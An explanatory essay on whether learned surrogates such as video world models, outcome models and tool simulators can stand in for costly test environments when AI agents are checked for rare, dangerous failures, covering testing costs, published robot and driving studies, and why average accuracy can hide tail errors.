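# Can learned simulators replace expensive test environments when AI agents are tested for rare, dangerous failures?

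## Rare failures, expensive tests and the models meant to replace them

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include a program that steers a car, a neural network that moves a robot arm, and a language model that edits files and calls online services. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, though robotics papers often use "policy" to mean the whole agent. Before release, developers run the agent many times in a test environment and count how often it fails. The environment may be a physics simulator, a real robot or real software, and each run takes time, costs money or risks damage. A surrogate is a model, usually learned from data, that takes fewer resources to run and either imitates the test environment or predicts how a test in it would end. Engineers have used surrogates for decades to save computing time. It is much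 less clear whether a surrogate can replace the test environment when testing for rare, dangerous failures, because the data it learns from will contain few or no such failures.

### What it costs to see a rare failure

A failure is any violation of a safety requirement that the testers have written down, for instance that the car must not hit a pedestrian. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the failure probability as an average over everything that may vary from run to run:

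P(fail) = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ]

Here x stands for the conditions of one run (the weather, the other drivers, the starting position), f(x) for the course the run takes, and ψ for the set of safe courses. The bracket equals 1 for a failed run and 0 for a safe one, and the average weights each x by how likely it is in real operation. The failure probability therefore depends on both the agent and its operating conditions, so the same car has a different failure probability in Phoenix than in a Norwegian winter.

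Plain Monte Carlo testing estimates this number in the obvious way. The tester draws n sets of conditions at random from the operating distribution, runs the agent on each, and divides the failures by n. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the result is √(p(1−p)/n), and for small p the error relative to p itself is about 1/√(np). Since np is the number of failures the tester should expect to see, precision depends on failures seen and hardly at all on safe runs. For an agent that fails once in a million runs, with 30 seconds to a run, the arithmetic comes out like this:

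| Aim | Runs needed | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 3 million | 2.9 years |
| Ten failures expected; rate known to within about a third | 10 million | 9.5 years |
| A hundred failures expected; rate known to within about a tenth | 100 million | 95 years |

Running a hundred machines in parallel would cut the 9.5 years to about five weeks. A large company can afford that for a simulator, but few could afford a hundred robot arms. The testing also has to start over for each new version of the agent.

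Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured this problem on their own agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. One agent, a simulated humanoid trained to stand, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have taken 77 hours on average to produce a single fall. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, so a tester with an ordinary budget would probably have reported no falls. Self-driving cars require even more testing by the same reasoning. If a company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, it must drive at least about 100 million miles to learn whether its car is good enough.

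Tests of language-model agents can be dangerous as well as expensive. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an unreleased model tested on live systems could leak data or make damaging changes, which are the kinds of harm the test is meant to predict.

### Three kinds of surrogate

Engineers faced the problem of expensive tests long before AI agents existed. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*, describe how aircraft designers and climate modellers came to keep several models of the same system that need different amounts of computation. Some of the faster models leave out part of the physics or use a coarser grid, some project the governing equations onto a few dominant patterns, and some fit a curve through past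 inputs and outputs of the full model. The best-known curve-fitting method is kriging, or Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between known results and attaches an error estimate to each prediction. Researchers have also used it to estimate failure probabilities. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, cite a method of this type by Vazquez and Bect from 2009 and another by Wang, Lin and Li from 2016. Software testers later used surrogates for driver-assistance systems and for a satellite model whose full test, according to *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), would take months or even years.

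Moss and colleagues built an outcome surrogate, a model that maps a test's settings directly to pass, fail or a severity score without simulating the episode in between. The agent component they tested was a neural network that detects the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera, and it failed a test if it missed the runway. Each test had two settings, the glide angle and the distance to the runway. A flight simulator rendered the image for each test, and the team fitted a Gaussian process to the settings and results. After 999 simulator runs, this surrogate could predict the result for any combination of angle and distance with almost no computation. The team estimated the failure probability at 0.58% by averaging the surrogate's predictions, weighted by how likely each approach is in flight, rather than by counting observed failures.

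A world model simulates the episode. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that takes the current state or observation and an action, and predicts what comes next. The agent receives the predicted observation, chooses its next action, receives the next prediction, and so on until the run ends. Researchers call one such run a rollout, and call the arrangement closed-loop because the agent and the simulator respond to each other. Hou, Li and colleagues trace the idea from Kenneth Craik's writing in 1943, through control theory, to a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber that helped revive it in machine learning. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) built a world model from Veo, a video generator already trained on a large collection of general video. The team trained it further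 on robot recordings so that, given the current view from four cameras and a planned sequence of arm positions, it generates the frames the cameras would record. Human raters watched the eight-second videos and marked success or failure.

For agents that work in software, the surrogate is often a tool simulator, a language model that writes the replies that files, programs or online services would have given. If the agent asks for the contents of a folder, the simulator writes a plausible listing. If the agent then deletes a file and asks again, the new listing should no longer include it. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) scores both the text returned to the agent and the change in the stored data, because a simulator can get one right and the other wrong. Many tool simulators have no special training. Williams and colleagues gave a general model the original conversation, a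 copy of the code as it stood on the day of that conversation, past tool calls with their real replies, and read-only access to network services at the time of the test. Other simulators are trained for the purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on calls they had executed in real code, and *GlobeBench* (2026) mentions Qwen-AgentWorld, which Zuo and colleagues trained across seven domains of agent work.

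The arithmetic in the table above still applies to all of these models. Even a perfect simulator has to run often enough for the rare event to occur, and Williams and colleagues say their own method would probably miss a one-in-10-million catastrophe if it simulated a million conversations. The problem is smallest for outcome surrogates, because each prediction takes very little compute, and largest for video models that have to generate every frame.

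### Four jobs, in rising order of difficulty

People who say that a surrogate "works" may mean that it helps a developer rank several agents, find failures, estimate how often failures occur, or certify that failures are rarer than some limit.

Ranking agents requires the least accuracy from a surrogate. Suppose three agents succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real trials, and a surrogate predicts 60%, 50% and 40%. The order is right and the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the predicted failure rate for the best agent is four times too high. Existing world models have shown bias in both directions. The Gemini Robotics Team compared eight versions of a robot policy, and the video model put them in nearly the right order but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The two world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy instead, but the better one still tracked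 the differences between policies fairly well. Either bias is tolerable when choosing which policy to develop further.

Such rankings also depend on common failures. The Gemini comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs would probably not appear in any of them. Ranking agents by their rare failures is much harder. When Uesato and colleagues tried this with 50 humanoid agents using random testing, 36 did not fail during the tests, so the testers could not rank those 36 against each other.

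Testers can also tolerate some simulator errors when they are looking for failures, because they can repeat each suspected failure in the original environment and discard the false alarms. The Gemini team edited hazards into its scenes and watched what the policy did in the generated video. The robot arm touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. Both failures happened again when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props. The method therefore found real failures, but the results don't show how common they are, such as whether the arm would touch a hand once in ten such scenes or once in ten thousand.

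A successful search can give a misleading failure rate because it deliberately seeks out failures. In the runway study, 571 of the 999 tests ended in failure, where random sampling would have produced about six. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test by how likely its conditions are in real operation, but only if the search has reached every region where failures occur. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), search methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Moss and colleagues compared how well several search strategies found failures and estimated their probability, giving each strategy 90 tests on a toy problem with two disconnected failure regions and a known failure probability. The strategy that sampled only where the surrogate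 predicted failure found the most failures, in 71% of its tests, but its probability estimate was off by 22%. Pure exploration of the uncertain areas found failures in only 4% of tests and produced an estimate within about 4% of the true value.

Certification is harder still, because it requires a claim about everything the tester has not seen. An estimate of one failure in two million runs shows that the true rate is below one in a million only if the estimate's error can be bounded. Part of that error comes from missed failures, which are tests that fail in the original environment but that the surrogate rates as safe. Running the surrogate more times will not reveal them. Moss and colleagues offer their runway analysis as a supplement to the usual certification procedures for an autonomous cargo aircraft, and they suggest flying a sample of the safer test points to check the simulator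 against reality. This caution seems right, because their final number depends on the surrogate, the flight simulator under it, and an assumed distribution of landing approaches.

### What it means to keep a failure mode

A failure mode is a distinct way of failing, with its own cause and conditions. Consider a car that fails to brake when a child steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, and suppose this happens once in a million trips. If the same car, tested in a surrogate, also crashes once in a million trips, but always because it drifts wide on roundabouts, then the two failure rates agree perfectly and the surrogate has lost the only failure that mattered. Agreement on a rate is therefore too weak a standard. A surrogate keeps a failure mode if three things hold, each within a tolerance fixed in advance:

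- The same conditions trigger it. The agent fails in this way in the surrogate under the conditions where it does so in the original environment, and stays safe where it stays safe there.
- It unfolds in the same way, with the same kind of error at the same stage of the task.
- It occurs about as often, when both environments draw their conditions from the same operating distribution.

The last requirement, on frequency, matters because most agents and environments have some randomness. The same scene might lead to failure one time in five or one time in five thousand, so a surrogate can reproduce the right scene with the wrong odds. In a fully deterministic test, the requirement would be nearly redundant, because the conditions that cause the failure and the likelihood of those conditions determine how often it happens. The tolerance on frequency should be set as a factor rather than a number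 of percentage points, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point on a one-in-a-million failure is a thousandfold error.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests world models for robots in a similar way, and one of its tasks shows how each requirement can break separately. A robot has to put a cloth into a basket. In the reference environment it picks up the cloth and drops it, but in the world model it reaches for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but a developer who trusted the world model would try to fix the robot's choice of target when the problem is its grip. In another comparison, the robot fails while placing the cloth in the reference environment, but fails earlier, while carrying it, in the world model. When the basket is somewhat further from its usual place, success in the reference environment collapses while the world model still predicts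 high success, so it misses the failure.

### Where opinions divide

One view is that a sufficiently good surrogate can replace the original environment for most testing, including for rare failures. The Gemini Robotics Team comes close to this view. It presents video models as fit for the "entire spectrum of policy evaluation use cases", but also recommends careful small-scale tests on hardware.

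Sceptics reply that a surrogate learns mostly from ordinary runs and will be least reliable in the tail of the distribution, where rare failures lie. Peherstorfer and colleagues raised a more general version of this worry before video world models existed. They wrote that when a model that needs less compute replaces the original, the quality of the final answer is "typically unknown".

A further position, based on their own remedy, is that testers should use the surrogate to choose the tests and the original environment to determine the results. The surrogate then makes testing faster, and its errors waste some runs or slow the search but don't determine the results.

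Some methods use a surrogate for confident cases and the original simulator for doubtful ones. *SimFusion* (2026) uses one such driving-test method, adapted from Jodat and colleagues, as a baseline. The surrogate predicts a score for each new scenario, with a margin of error. If the whole margin falls on the passing side or the failing side, the method accepts the prediction without running the expensive simulator. If the margin includes both passing and failing scores, the method runs the simulator to get the result. The margin comes from the surrogate's average error on validation data, so a confident mistake about an unusual scenario would go unchecked.

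Much of the disagreement is about facts. Can a model reproduce a failure that was rare or absent in its training data? Do small prediction errors cancel or build up over a long rollout, and does an agent learn to exploit them? The published evidence for world models is mostly that success rates in the model match those in the original environment, and how far this match extends to failures is an open question. Tool simulators have an additional difficulty because a language model has to keep track of files and accounts that exist only in its text. Certification depends on all of these issues, and on how many runs in the original environment are needed to rule out the failures that the learned simulator misses.

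## The case for replacing the original environment

The case for replacement is easiest to make for robots, because real trials with them are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 test runs of OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy, or 2.4 minutes a run. At that pace, the three million runs that give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure would take 120,000 hours, about sixty years of full-time work for one person. Real runs are also not strictly comparable, since nobody can put a crumpled cloth back exactly as it was. A world model can start every policy from the same image as often as the tester likes, and a simulated arm can't injure anyone if it swings the wrong way. Williams and colleagues make much the same argument for simulating a language model's deployment before its release.

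Hand-built physics simulators share those advantages, so the case for a learned model needs a further argument. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue that although there are countless tasks and policies, there is only one physical world, and the same laws govern all of it. Earlier researchers usually trained a predictive model for a single task, where learning how the world responds can be harder than learning the task itself. A model trained on many robots and tasks can combine evidence from all of them. If it learned the common regularities well enough, researchers could use it to test any policy on any task, including policies that nobody has trained yet. A new test would then need only a photograph and an instruction. In a physics simulator, someone has to model every object in the scene, and the Gemini Robotics Team reports that making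 the scene look realistic can take experts months.

### How a video world model tests a robot

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a two-armed robot can put a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, a task from the Gemini study. With a video world model, the test runs like this:

1. The tester photographs the real scene through the robot's own cameras, and gives the agent the images and the instruction.
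2. The agent chooses its next movements. The Gemini policies choose one second of movement at a time, at 50 steps a second.
3. The world model takes the current images and the chosen movements, and generates the frames that the cameras would have recorded if the arms had moved that way.
4. The agent receives the latest generated frame and chooses again. Steps 3 and 4 alternate until the episode ends.
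5. A judge, either a person or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

Only the first image is real. After that, the agent reacts to the model's predictions. The tester repeats the test n times and estimates the success rate as

ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ R̂(vᵢ, g)

where vᵢ is the i-th generated video, g is the task, and R̂ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate can go wrong because n is small, because the video differs from what would really have happened, or because the judge misreads the video. Running more episodes cures only the first of these.

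The video has to follow the agent's actions, which is hard because a video generator learns what usually happens next, and in most robot recordings the arm picks up the cup. If the agent closes its gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup, the generator must show it missing. According to *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, current designs struggle with this even when their training data includes extra failures.

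Builders have tried several remedies. In *WorldGym*, a later version of the 2025 study, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues removed the actions from some training clips. The model can then predict the next frames both with and without the action and exaggerate the difference, according to PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, an online summary. In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fed their video model the policy's internal representation of its next action instead of the commanded positions. With this encoding, the model's scores correlated with real success rates at 0.94. When they encoded the actions with a widely used compression method, the correlation was −0.86, so the model ranked the policies nearly backwards. Ma and colleagues compared seven video models and four ways of encoding actions, and concluded that following the actions faithfully over a long rollout matters more than producing realistic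 frames, so testers can't judge an evaluator by how convincing its videos look.

The judge needs checking too. Quevedo, Liang and Yang used GPT-4o, and tested it on videos whose outcome they already knew. It rarely passed a failed run, but it marked 19% of the successful runs on a real robot as failures. This would lower a robot's measured success rate from 80% to about 65%, which is tolerable when comparing policies if all their scores are lowered in the same way. But if a robot fails only once in a million runs, the judge would report about 190,000 false failures along with the real one. Human raters are more trustworthy, but grading a million videos would take some eleven million ratings at the rate used in the Runway study described below, where about ten people graded each of 1,450 videos.

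### What the comparisons with real robots support

Chen, Eager Leavitt and colleagues (2026) tested eight policies for a single robot arm in a world model made by their employer, the video-generation company Runway (*Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*). They took the starting images and the real results from RoboArena, a benchmark of real-robot trials. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* describes a similar test against the RoboArena leaderboard, with a vision-language model as the judge. The table lists these with the other main comparisons and shows which of the four jobs (ranking agents, finding failures, estimating their rate and certifying an upper limit) each result supports.

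| Study | What the team compared | Agreement | Job supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 policy versions, 5 tasks, over 1,600 real trials | Order nearly right; predicted success too low | Ranking, finding failures |
| Quevedo and colleagues, 2025 version | 1 policy, with and without added noise, against a physics simulator | Order right; errors from −31 to +41 points | Ranking |
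| Quevedo and colleagues, later version | 3 policies, 17 real-robot tasks | Mean error of 3.3 points | Ranking, estimating common failures |
| Li and colleagues | 4 policies, over 1,000 real trials | Mean correlation of 0.94 on three tasks | Ranking |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 policies, 1,450 generated rollouts | Correlation of 0.95 | Ranking |
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation* | 8 policies, 4,188 generated rollouts | Correlation of 0.989 | Ranking |

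There is good evidence that learned simulators can rank policies. Teams using different video models and robots have repeatedly found that better policies score higher in the generated videos. The correlations are less precise than they look, though, because each is based on only a handful of policies. If the eight policies in the Runway study were a random sample, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.95 would run from about 0.74 to 0.99.

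Several of these studies also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the surrogate ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest gap between its real score and any of theirs. The measure is the average of these gaps over all policies. Chen and colleagues obtained 0.033 and describe the worst-case error between any pair as negligible. But an average can't show that, because with eight policies, a single swapped pair whose real scores differ by 13 points out of 100 would also give 0.033. More reassuringly, their model correctly identified the best and worst policies, and misranked only policies of similar quality.

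The Gemini study shows that a model's rankings can still hold when the scene changes. The team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to photographs of its test scenes. It then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the model predicted that the soft toys would reduce performance least, the new cloth background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The real results broadly matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The model was less able to distinguish between the policies when the object was unfamiliar, because they all did badly.

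Estimating how often a policy fails is a harder test, and the results conflict. The Gemini team's predicted success rates were too low in both ordinary and edited scenes. The team summarized its results with correlation and rank violation, neither of which measures the size of this error. The best result comes from the later version of WorldGym. PaperNotes lists real success rates of 18.5%, 20.0% and 70.6% for three policies, against predictions of 15.5%, 23.8% and 67.4%. Each policy had ten real trials on each of 17 tasks, so the real rates are uncertain by about three points, and the predictions are about as close as could be expected. Predictions for individual tasks matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.78, so some of the errors must have cancelled in the averages. These policies also fail in roughly 30% to 80% of runs, so the close match is little evidence that the simulator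 can estimate the rate of rare failures.

The 2025 version reports less favourable results. It used LIBERO, a hand-built physics simulator, as the original environment, and trained the world model partly on runs of the same policy it later tested. The world model underestimated that policy's success rate on all four groups of tasks, by between 16 points (72% in LIBERO, 56% predicted) and 31 points (47% in LIBERO, 16% predicted). Adding random noise to the policy's actions then made it clumsy in ways that the training data did not cover. Its success rate in LIBERO fell to 9%, but the world model predicted 50%, so it would have missed failures in at least 41 of every 100 runs. Because the world model's predictions were too low for familiar behaviour and too high for unfamiliar behaviour, a developer could not treat them as a safe lower bound or fix them with a single correction.

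The Gemini safety tests are the strongest evidence that learned simulators can find failures. The team generated pairs of scenes and requests, then used another Gemini model to keep only those in which the scene contained a hazard, the danger was apparent only from the image and the request together, and something about the task was ambiguous, such as which bottle to pick up or how to hold a knife. The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on electronics, because a filter can reject those without simulation. The failures it confirmed with props, including the one in which the arm touched a person's hand, therefore depended on what the policy did during the episode, which inspecting the request alone would not show. But the team doesn't report how many alarms were false, or how many scenes looked safe in the video and proved dangerous with props, so nobody can calculate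 what share of the dangerous behaviour the method finds.

Ordinary failures in the generated videos can also be informative. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the Gemini policy went for a banana instead, and many of its failures with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern. A developer can act on that, for example by collecting more data with unusual objects, whereas a drop in the success rate doesn't show what to fix.

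Li and colleagues suggest using breakdowns in the generated video to detect dangerous behaviour. When one of their policies suddenly raised both of the robot's arms straight up, the corresponding video broke up into a mosaic. This might work as a cheap alarm for actions far outside the training data, but the video broke down because the model could not represent the action, whether or not the action was dangerous. A robot arm pressing slightly too hard on someone's fingers would probably look normal in the video.

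None of these studies attempts certification, and the builders often claim less than full replacement. Li and colleagues say they aim to rank policies consistently with real trials, not to replace those trials entirely. Chen and colleagues call their model a "practical substitute for hardware evaluation", but limit their finding to ranking and recommend physical tests for the top performers. Ma and colleagues want a world model to preserve a policy's "risk profile" as well as its rank, but their main measure is the correlation between success rates, which would not detect mismatches like those in the cloth-and-basket runs of *WorldFailBench*.

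### Staging events that vehicles hardly ever meet

The argument most relevant to rare failures comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a world model in February 2026. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and adapted it to produce both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses). Waymo argues that most simulation models in the industry are limited to what a company's cars have encountered, because they learn only from its own driving records. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of video, so it can simulate events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

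Engineers can change a scene with a written prompt, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or make the car take a different route than it actually took. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

A little probability shows why this could matter so much. For a particular hazard c, the chance of meeting it and failing is

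P(c and fail) = P(c) × P(fail | c)

Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the road facing the wrong way on one trip in a million, and a self-driving car mishandles one such encounter in five. Random testing would take five million trips, on average, to produce one such failure, while a tester who can stage the truck needs about five runs. The simulator doesn't have to reproduce how rare the truck is, because that is accounted for by P(c), the probability of encountering it, which a company can estimate from traffic records. For example, Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, so an event that occurs once in 100 million miles should have turned up about twice.

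This handles rarity much better than running an ordinary simulation for longer. However, someone has to think of the hazard first, and the method helps little with failures that have no visible trigger, such as an unlucky sequence of small errors on an empty road. P(fail | c) must also be right, so the car must behave in the generated scene as it would in the real one.

Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no measured comparison with real drives. The videos show that the model can generate an elephant, but not whether the car would respond to a real one in the same way. That depends partly on things that video shows poorly, such as how slippery the road is. Several of the demonstrations include snow. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 49 metres on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2. If the scene looks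 snowy but the simulated car brakes as though the road were dry, the test could show a safe stop where a real car would crash. To avoid this, either the world model or a separate model of the car's motion has to simulate the tyres' grip correctly.

Waymo is well placed to check simulations of events its cars have recorded. One of its demonstrations starts as a recording of a vehicle driving the wrong way and then switches to generated images. The company could keep a set of such encounters out of the training data, start a simulation a few seconds before each one, and compare when the simulated car brakes and how much room it leaves with what happened on the road. The elephant encounter has no real counterpart to compare against, so confidence in that simulation would have to rest on the model's accuracy on rare events that do, plus some reason to think that elephants are not much harder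 to simulate.

### How far to trust the original simulator

Defenders of world models have a fair objection to judging them against a hand-built physics simulator. Such a simulator contains only the effects its engineers put in, and the Gemini team points out that soft objects, liquids and people are difficult to model. Suppose a robot fails because a cloth catches on its gripper, but the simulator treats the cloth as a stiff sheet. That failure will never appear in the simulator, however many times it is run. A model trained on recordings of real cloth might show it, but a tester who took the simulator as the standard would wrongly count the result as a false alarm.

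Such simulators are widely used for testing, and Li and colleagues checked how well one of them matches reality. They recreated three of their tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulator with a copy of their robot, and adjusted its images to look more like the real scenes. They then took policies trained on real data and ran them in the simulator, in their world model and on the robot. The simulator's success rates correlated poorly with the robot's, at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.94 for the world model.

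The comparison is weak evidence that world models beat physics simulators in general. It covers few policies, and the team that ran it had built one of the systems compared. The policies had also learned from real camera images, so the simulator's artificial look may have caused errors even where its physics was sound. Better simulators also exist. Chen and colleagues compared Runway's world model with PolaRiS, which reconstructs real scenes from scans. On the types of policy that both had tested, PolaRiS reached a correlation of 0.98 with real-world results, nearly the same as the world model's 0.986.

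These figures imply that physics simulators can disagree sharply with one another. If two simulators correlated with reality at 0.41 and 0.98 on the same set of policies, their correlation with each other could be at most about 0.58. This is an illustration and not a measurement, because the published figures come from different policies and tasks. A developer who wants to replace a simulator with a surrogate therefore has to ask which simulator to replace, and whether that simulator's failures are the ones that matter.

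Recordings of the real world help only if they contain the physics behind the failure, and often they don't. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey by Ye, Fu and colleagues (November 2026), lists failures, recoveries and touch among the kinds of robot data that remain scarce. The gap shows in the generated videos. WorldGym (2025) reports that an orange vanished during one rollout and suggests that the training data may have contained too few frames of robots handling objects. In one of the Gemini team's videos, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another. A camera does not record force or friction directly, so the model has to infer them from how things move, and a dangerous grip may look just like a safe one until something breaks.

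Some indirect evidence suggests that learned models capture useful physics. *World-Gymnast* (2026) alternately improved a world model and the policy trained inside it, which contributed to better performance on real robots. But training mostly rewards what usually works, so a model can be good enough for training and still be wrong about a rare event such as a slip.

Physics simulators have an advantage over learned ones because their equations for gravity and contact, though approximate, still apply to scenes that nobody has recorded. A physics simulator can drop a glass from a height that appears in no training video and predict the fall fairly accurately, although it may predict the shattering very badly. Each kind of simulator will therefore miss some failures that the other exposes. When the two disagree about a test, neither result can be relied on, and someone has to run the test in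 the real world.

Checking a surrogate against the real world instead of the original simulator also makes every check take more work. A surrogate that imitates a physics simulator is comparatively easy to audit, because the tester can restore the simulator to exactly the same starting state and compare the two run by run. At 30 seconds a run, three million simulator runs take about ten days on a hundred machines. The same number of real trials would take the 120,000 hours of human work calculated at the start of this section, and no scene could be repeated exactly. A developer may be right to abandon a simulator that doesn't match the real world, but then loses the only reference that can run often enough to show a one-in-a-million failure.

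## The case against: a surrogate can be accurate on average and wrong about rare failures

Even if a surrogate closely matches a trusted original environment on thousands of fresh test runs, a sceptic can argue that the developer has learned little about one-in-a-million failures. Developers fit a surrogate by making its average error small and check it with another average, and rare failures contribute almost nothing to either. Two surrogates could therefore get the same excellent score even though one reproduces the rare failures and the other rates them all as safe.

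### How little a rare failure weighs

Engineers often reduce each test to a single number. A limit state function g gives every set of conditions x a score, positive if the system stays safe and negative if it fails. The conditions that score exactly zero form the failure boundary. For a self-driving car, g(x) might be the closest the car came to a pedestrian, minus a required gap of half a metre. The surrogate replaces g with an approximation ĝ. The most common measure of its accuracy, according to Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, is based on the mean square error, which splits into two parts:

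E[(g − ĝ)²] = (1 − p) × (mean square error on safe runs) + p × (mean square error on failed runs)

Here p is the failure probability. If p is one in a million and the surrogate's estimate of the gap is off by five metres in every failed run, the second part is 25 × 0.000001, or 0.000025 square metres. An error of five millimetres on every run would add the same amount. A fitting procedure that minimises this sum will therefore lose all accuracy on the failed runs if that reduces the error on the other runs by a few millimetres.

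The developer usually has no measurement of how accurate the surrogate is on rare failures. Checking it on new runs doesn't help, because if a failure occurs about once in a million runs, a random set of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing one.

A surrogate's average error limits how often it can be badly wrong. If the mean square error is e², the share of runs whose score is off by more than c can be at most e²/c², an inequality that Li and Xiu use in a proof. With a root mean square error of five centimetres, at most 1% of runs can be off by more than half a metre. But 1% is ten thousand times the failure rate, so every failure could be among the badly misjudged runs. Lowering the limit to one run in ten million would require a root mean square error of about 0.16 millimetres, which nobody expects of a learned model of traffic.

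### Two surrogates that converge to the wrong answer

Li and Xiu make a more surprising claim, which is that even unlimited accuracy may not be enough. They give two examples.

In one example, the true score is always exactly zero. Failure means a score below zero, so the system never fails. The surrogate's score is always −1/N, where N can be as large as anyone likes. At N = 1,000,000, the surrogate is off by only a millionth everywhere, not just on average. But −1/N is negative for every N, so the surrogate always predicts failure. Its estimated failure probability is 1, while the true probability is 0.

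The other example has a single input Z, equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The true score is −1 when Z is negative and 0 when Z is positive, so the system fails half the time. The surrogate is a polynomial fitted to this step. As the polynomial gains terms, its mean square error falls towards zero, but the failure probability it predicts stays near 3/4.

This happens because a polynomial can't jump and then stay flat, so it oscillates around the true value. On the left it oscillates around −1, stays below zero, and correctly predicts failure throughout, which contributes 1/2 to the failure probability. On the right it oscillates around 0 and is below zero over about half the range, which wrongly adds another 1/4. A straight-line fit gives a failure probability of 0.83 and a cubic gives 0.77, so adding terms moves the estimate towards 3/4 instead of the correct 1/2.

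Both examples depend on an unusual feature. A lump of probability lies exactly on the failure boundary: all of it in the first example, and half of it in the polynomial one. For a run on the boundary, the smallest error can change the verdict. Now suppose there is no such lump, and that the surrogate's score is never off by more than δ. It can then misjudge only those runs whose true score lies within δ of zero, so

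|estimated P(fail) − true P(fail)| ≤ P(−δ ≤ g(x) ≤ δ)

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as δ does. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, work this out for a class of physical models that includes underground water flow. They assume a worst-case limit on the error and a condition that rules out lumps, and prove that the error in the failure probability is then at most a constant times the worst-case error.

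The counterexamples therefore don't show that accurate surrogates are useless in general, but such cases may be more common for agents than for bridges. Suppose a tester scores each driving test by collision speed and counts anything above zero as a failure. Every safe run scores exactly zero, so almost all the probability is right at the failure threshold, and a smooth surrogate that predicts 0.01 km/h for a safe run has predicted a crash. The tester can fix this by using a score that varies among safe runs, such as the gap to the nearest pedestrian. It is harder to think of an equivalent score for an agent that either deletes the wrong folder or doesn't.

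The positive result also requires a worst-case limit on the surrogate's error, which is a far stronger condition than a low average error. Wagner and colleagues point out that this condition can fail even in their own setting when a material property has no upper or lower limit. Their simplest bound is on the absolute error, which they consider of limited interest because failure probabilities are so small. They also prove a bound that scales with a standard approximation to the failure probability, but it requires the failing conditions to form a convex region, so that everything on a straight line between two failing conditions also fails. A car that fails in dense fog and in low sun, but copes with the weather in between, does not meet that requirement.

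### What a 5% error does to a one-in-a-million failure

Even a small, simple error can make a surrogate miss most rare failures. Suppose the severity X of a run follows the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the system fails when X exceeds 4.753, which happens once in a million runs. Suppose also that a surrogate shrinks every output by 5%, predicting 0.95X. It does very well by the usual measures, since its correlation with the truth is a perfect 1 and its mean square error is only 0.25% of the variance. But it predicts a failure only when 0.95X exceeds 4.753, or when X exceeds about 5.003. It therefore classifies as safe all the failures between 4.753 and 5.003, which are about 72% of the total. Its estimate of the failure probability is 0.28 in a million, 3.5 times too low.

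| True failure rate | Failure threshold | With outputs shrunk by 5% | With outputs shrunk by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in a hundred | 1 | 8% too low | 16% too low |
| 1 in a thousand | 3.090 | 1.8 times too low | 3.4 times too low |
| 1 in a million | 4.753 | 3.5 times too low | 16 times too low |
| 1 in a billion | 5.998 | 7.3 times too low | 75 times too low |

The same surrogate is nearly right about common failures but badly wrong about rare ones. The bell curve falls off roughly as exp(−x²/2), so the further out the threshold is, the larger the share of the remaining probability that a given percentage shift in it removes. A developer who validated this surrogate on failures that occur 16% of the time would see an 8% error and might reasonably expect a similar error for rare ones.

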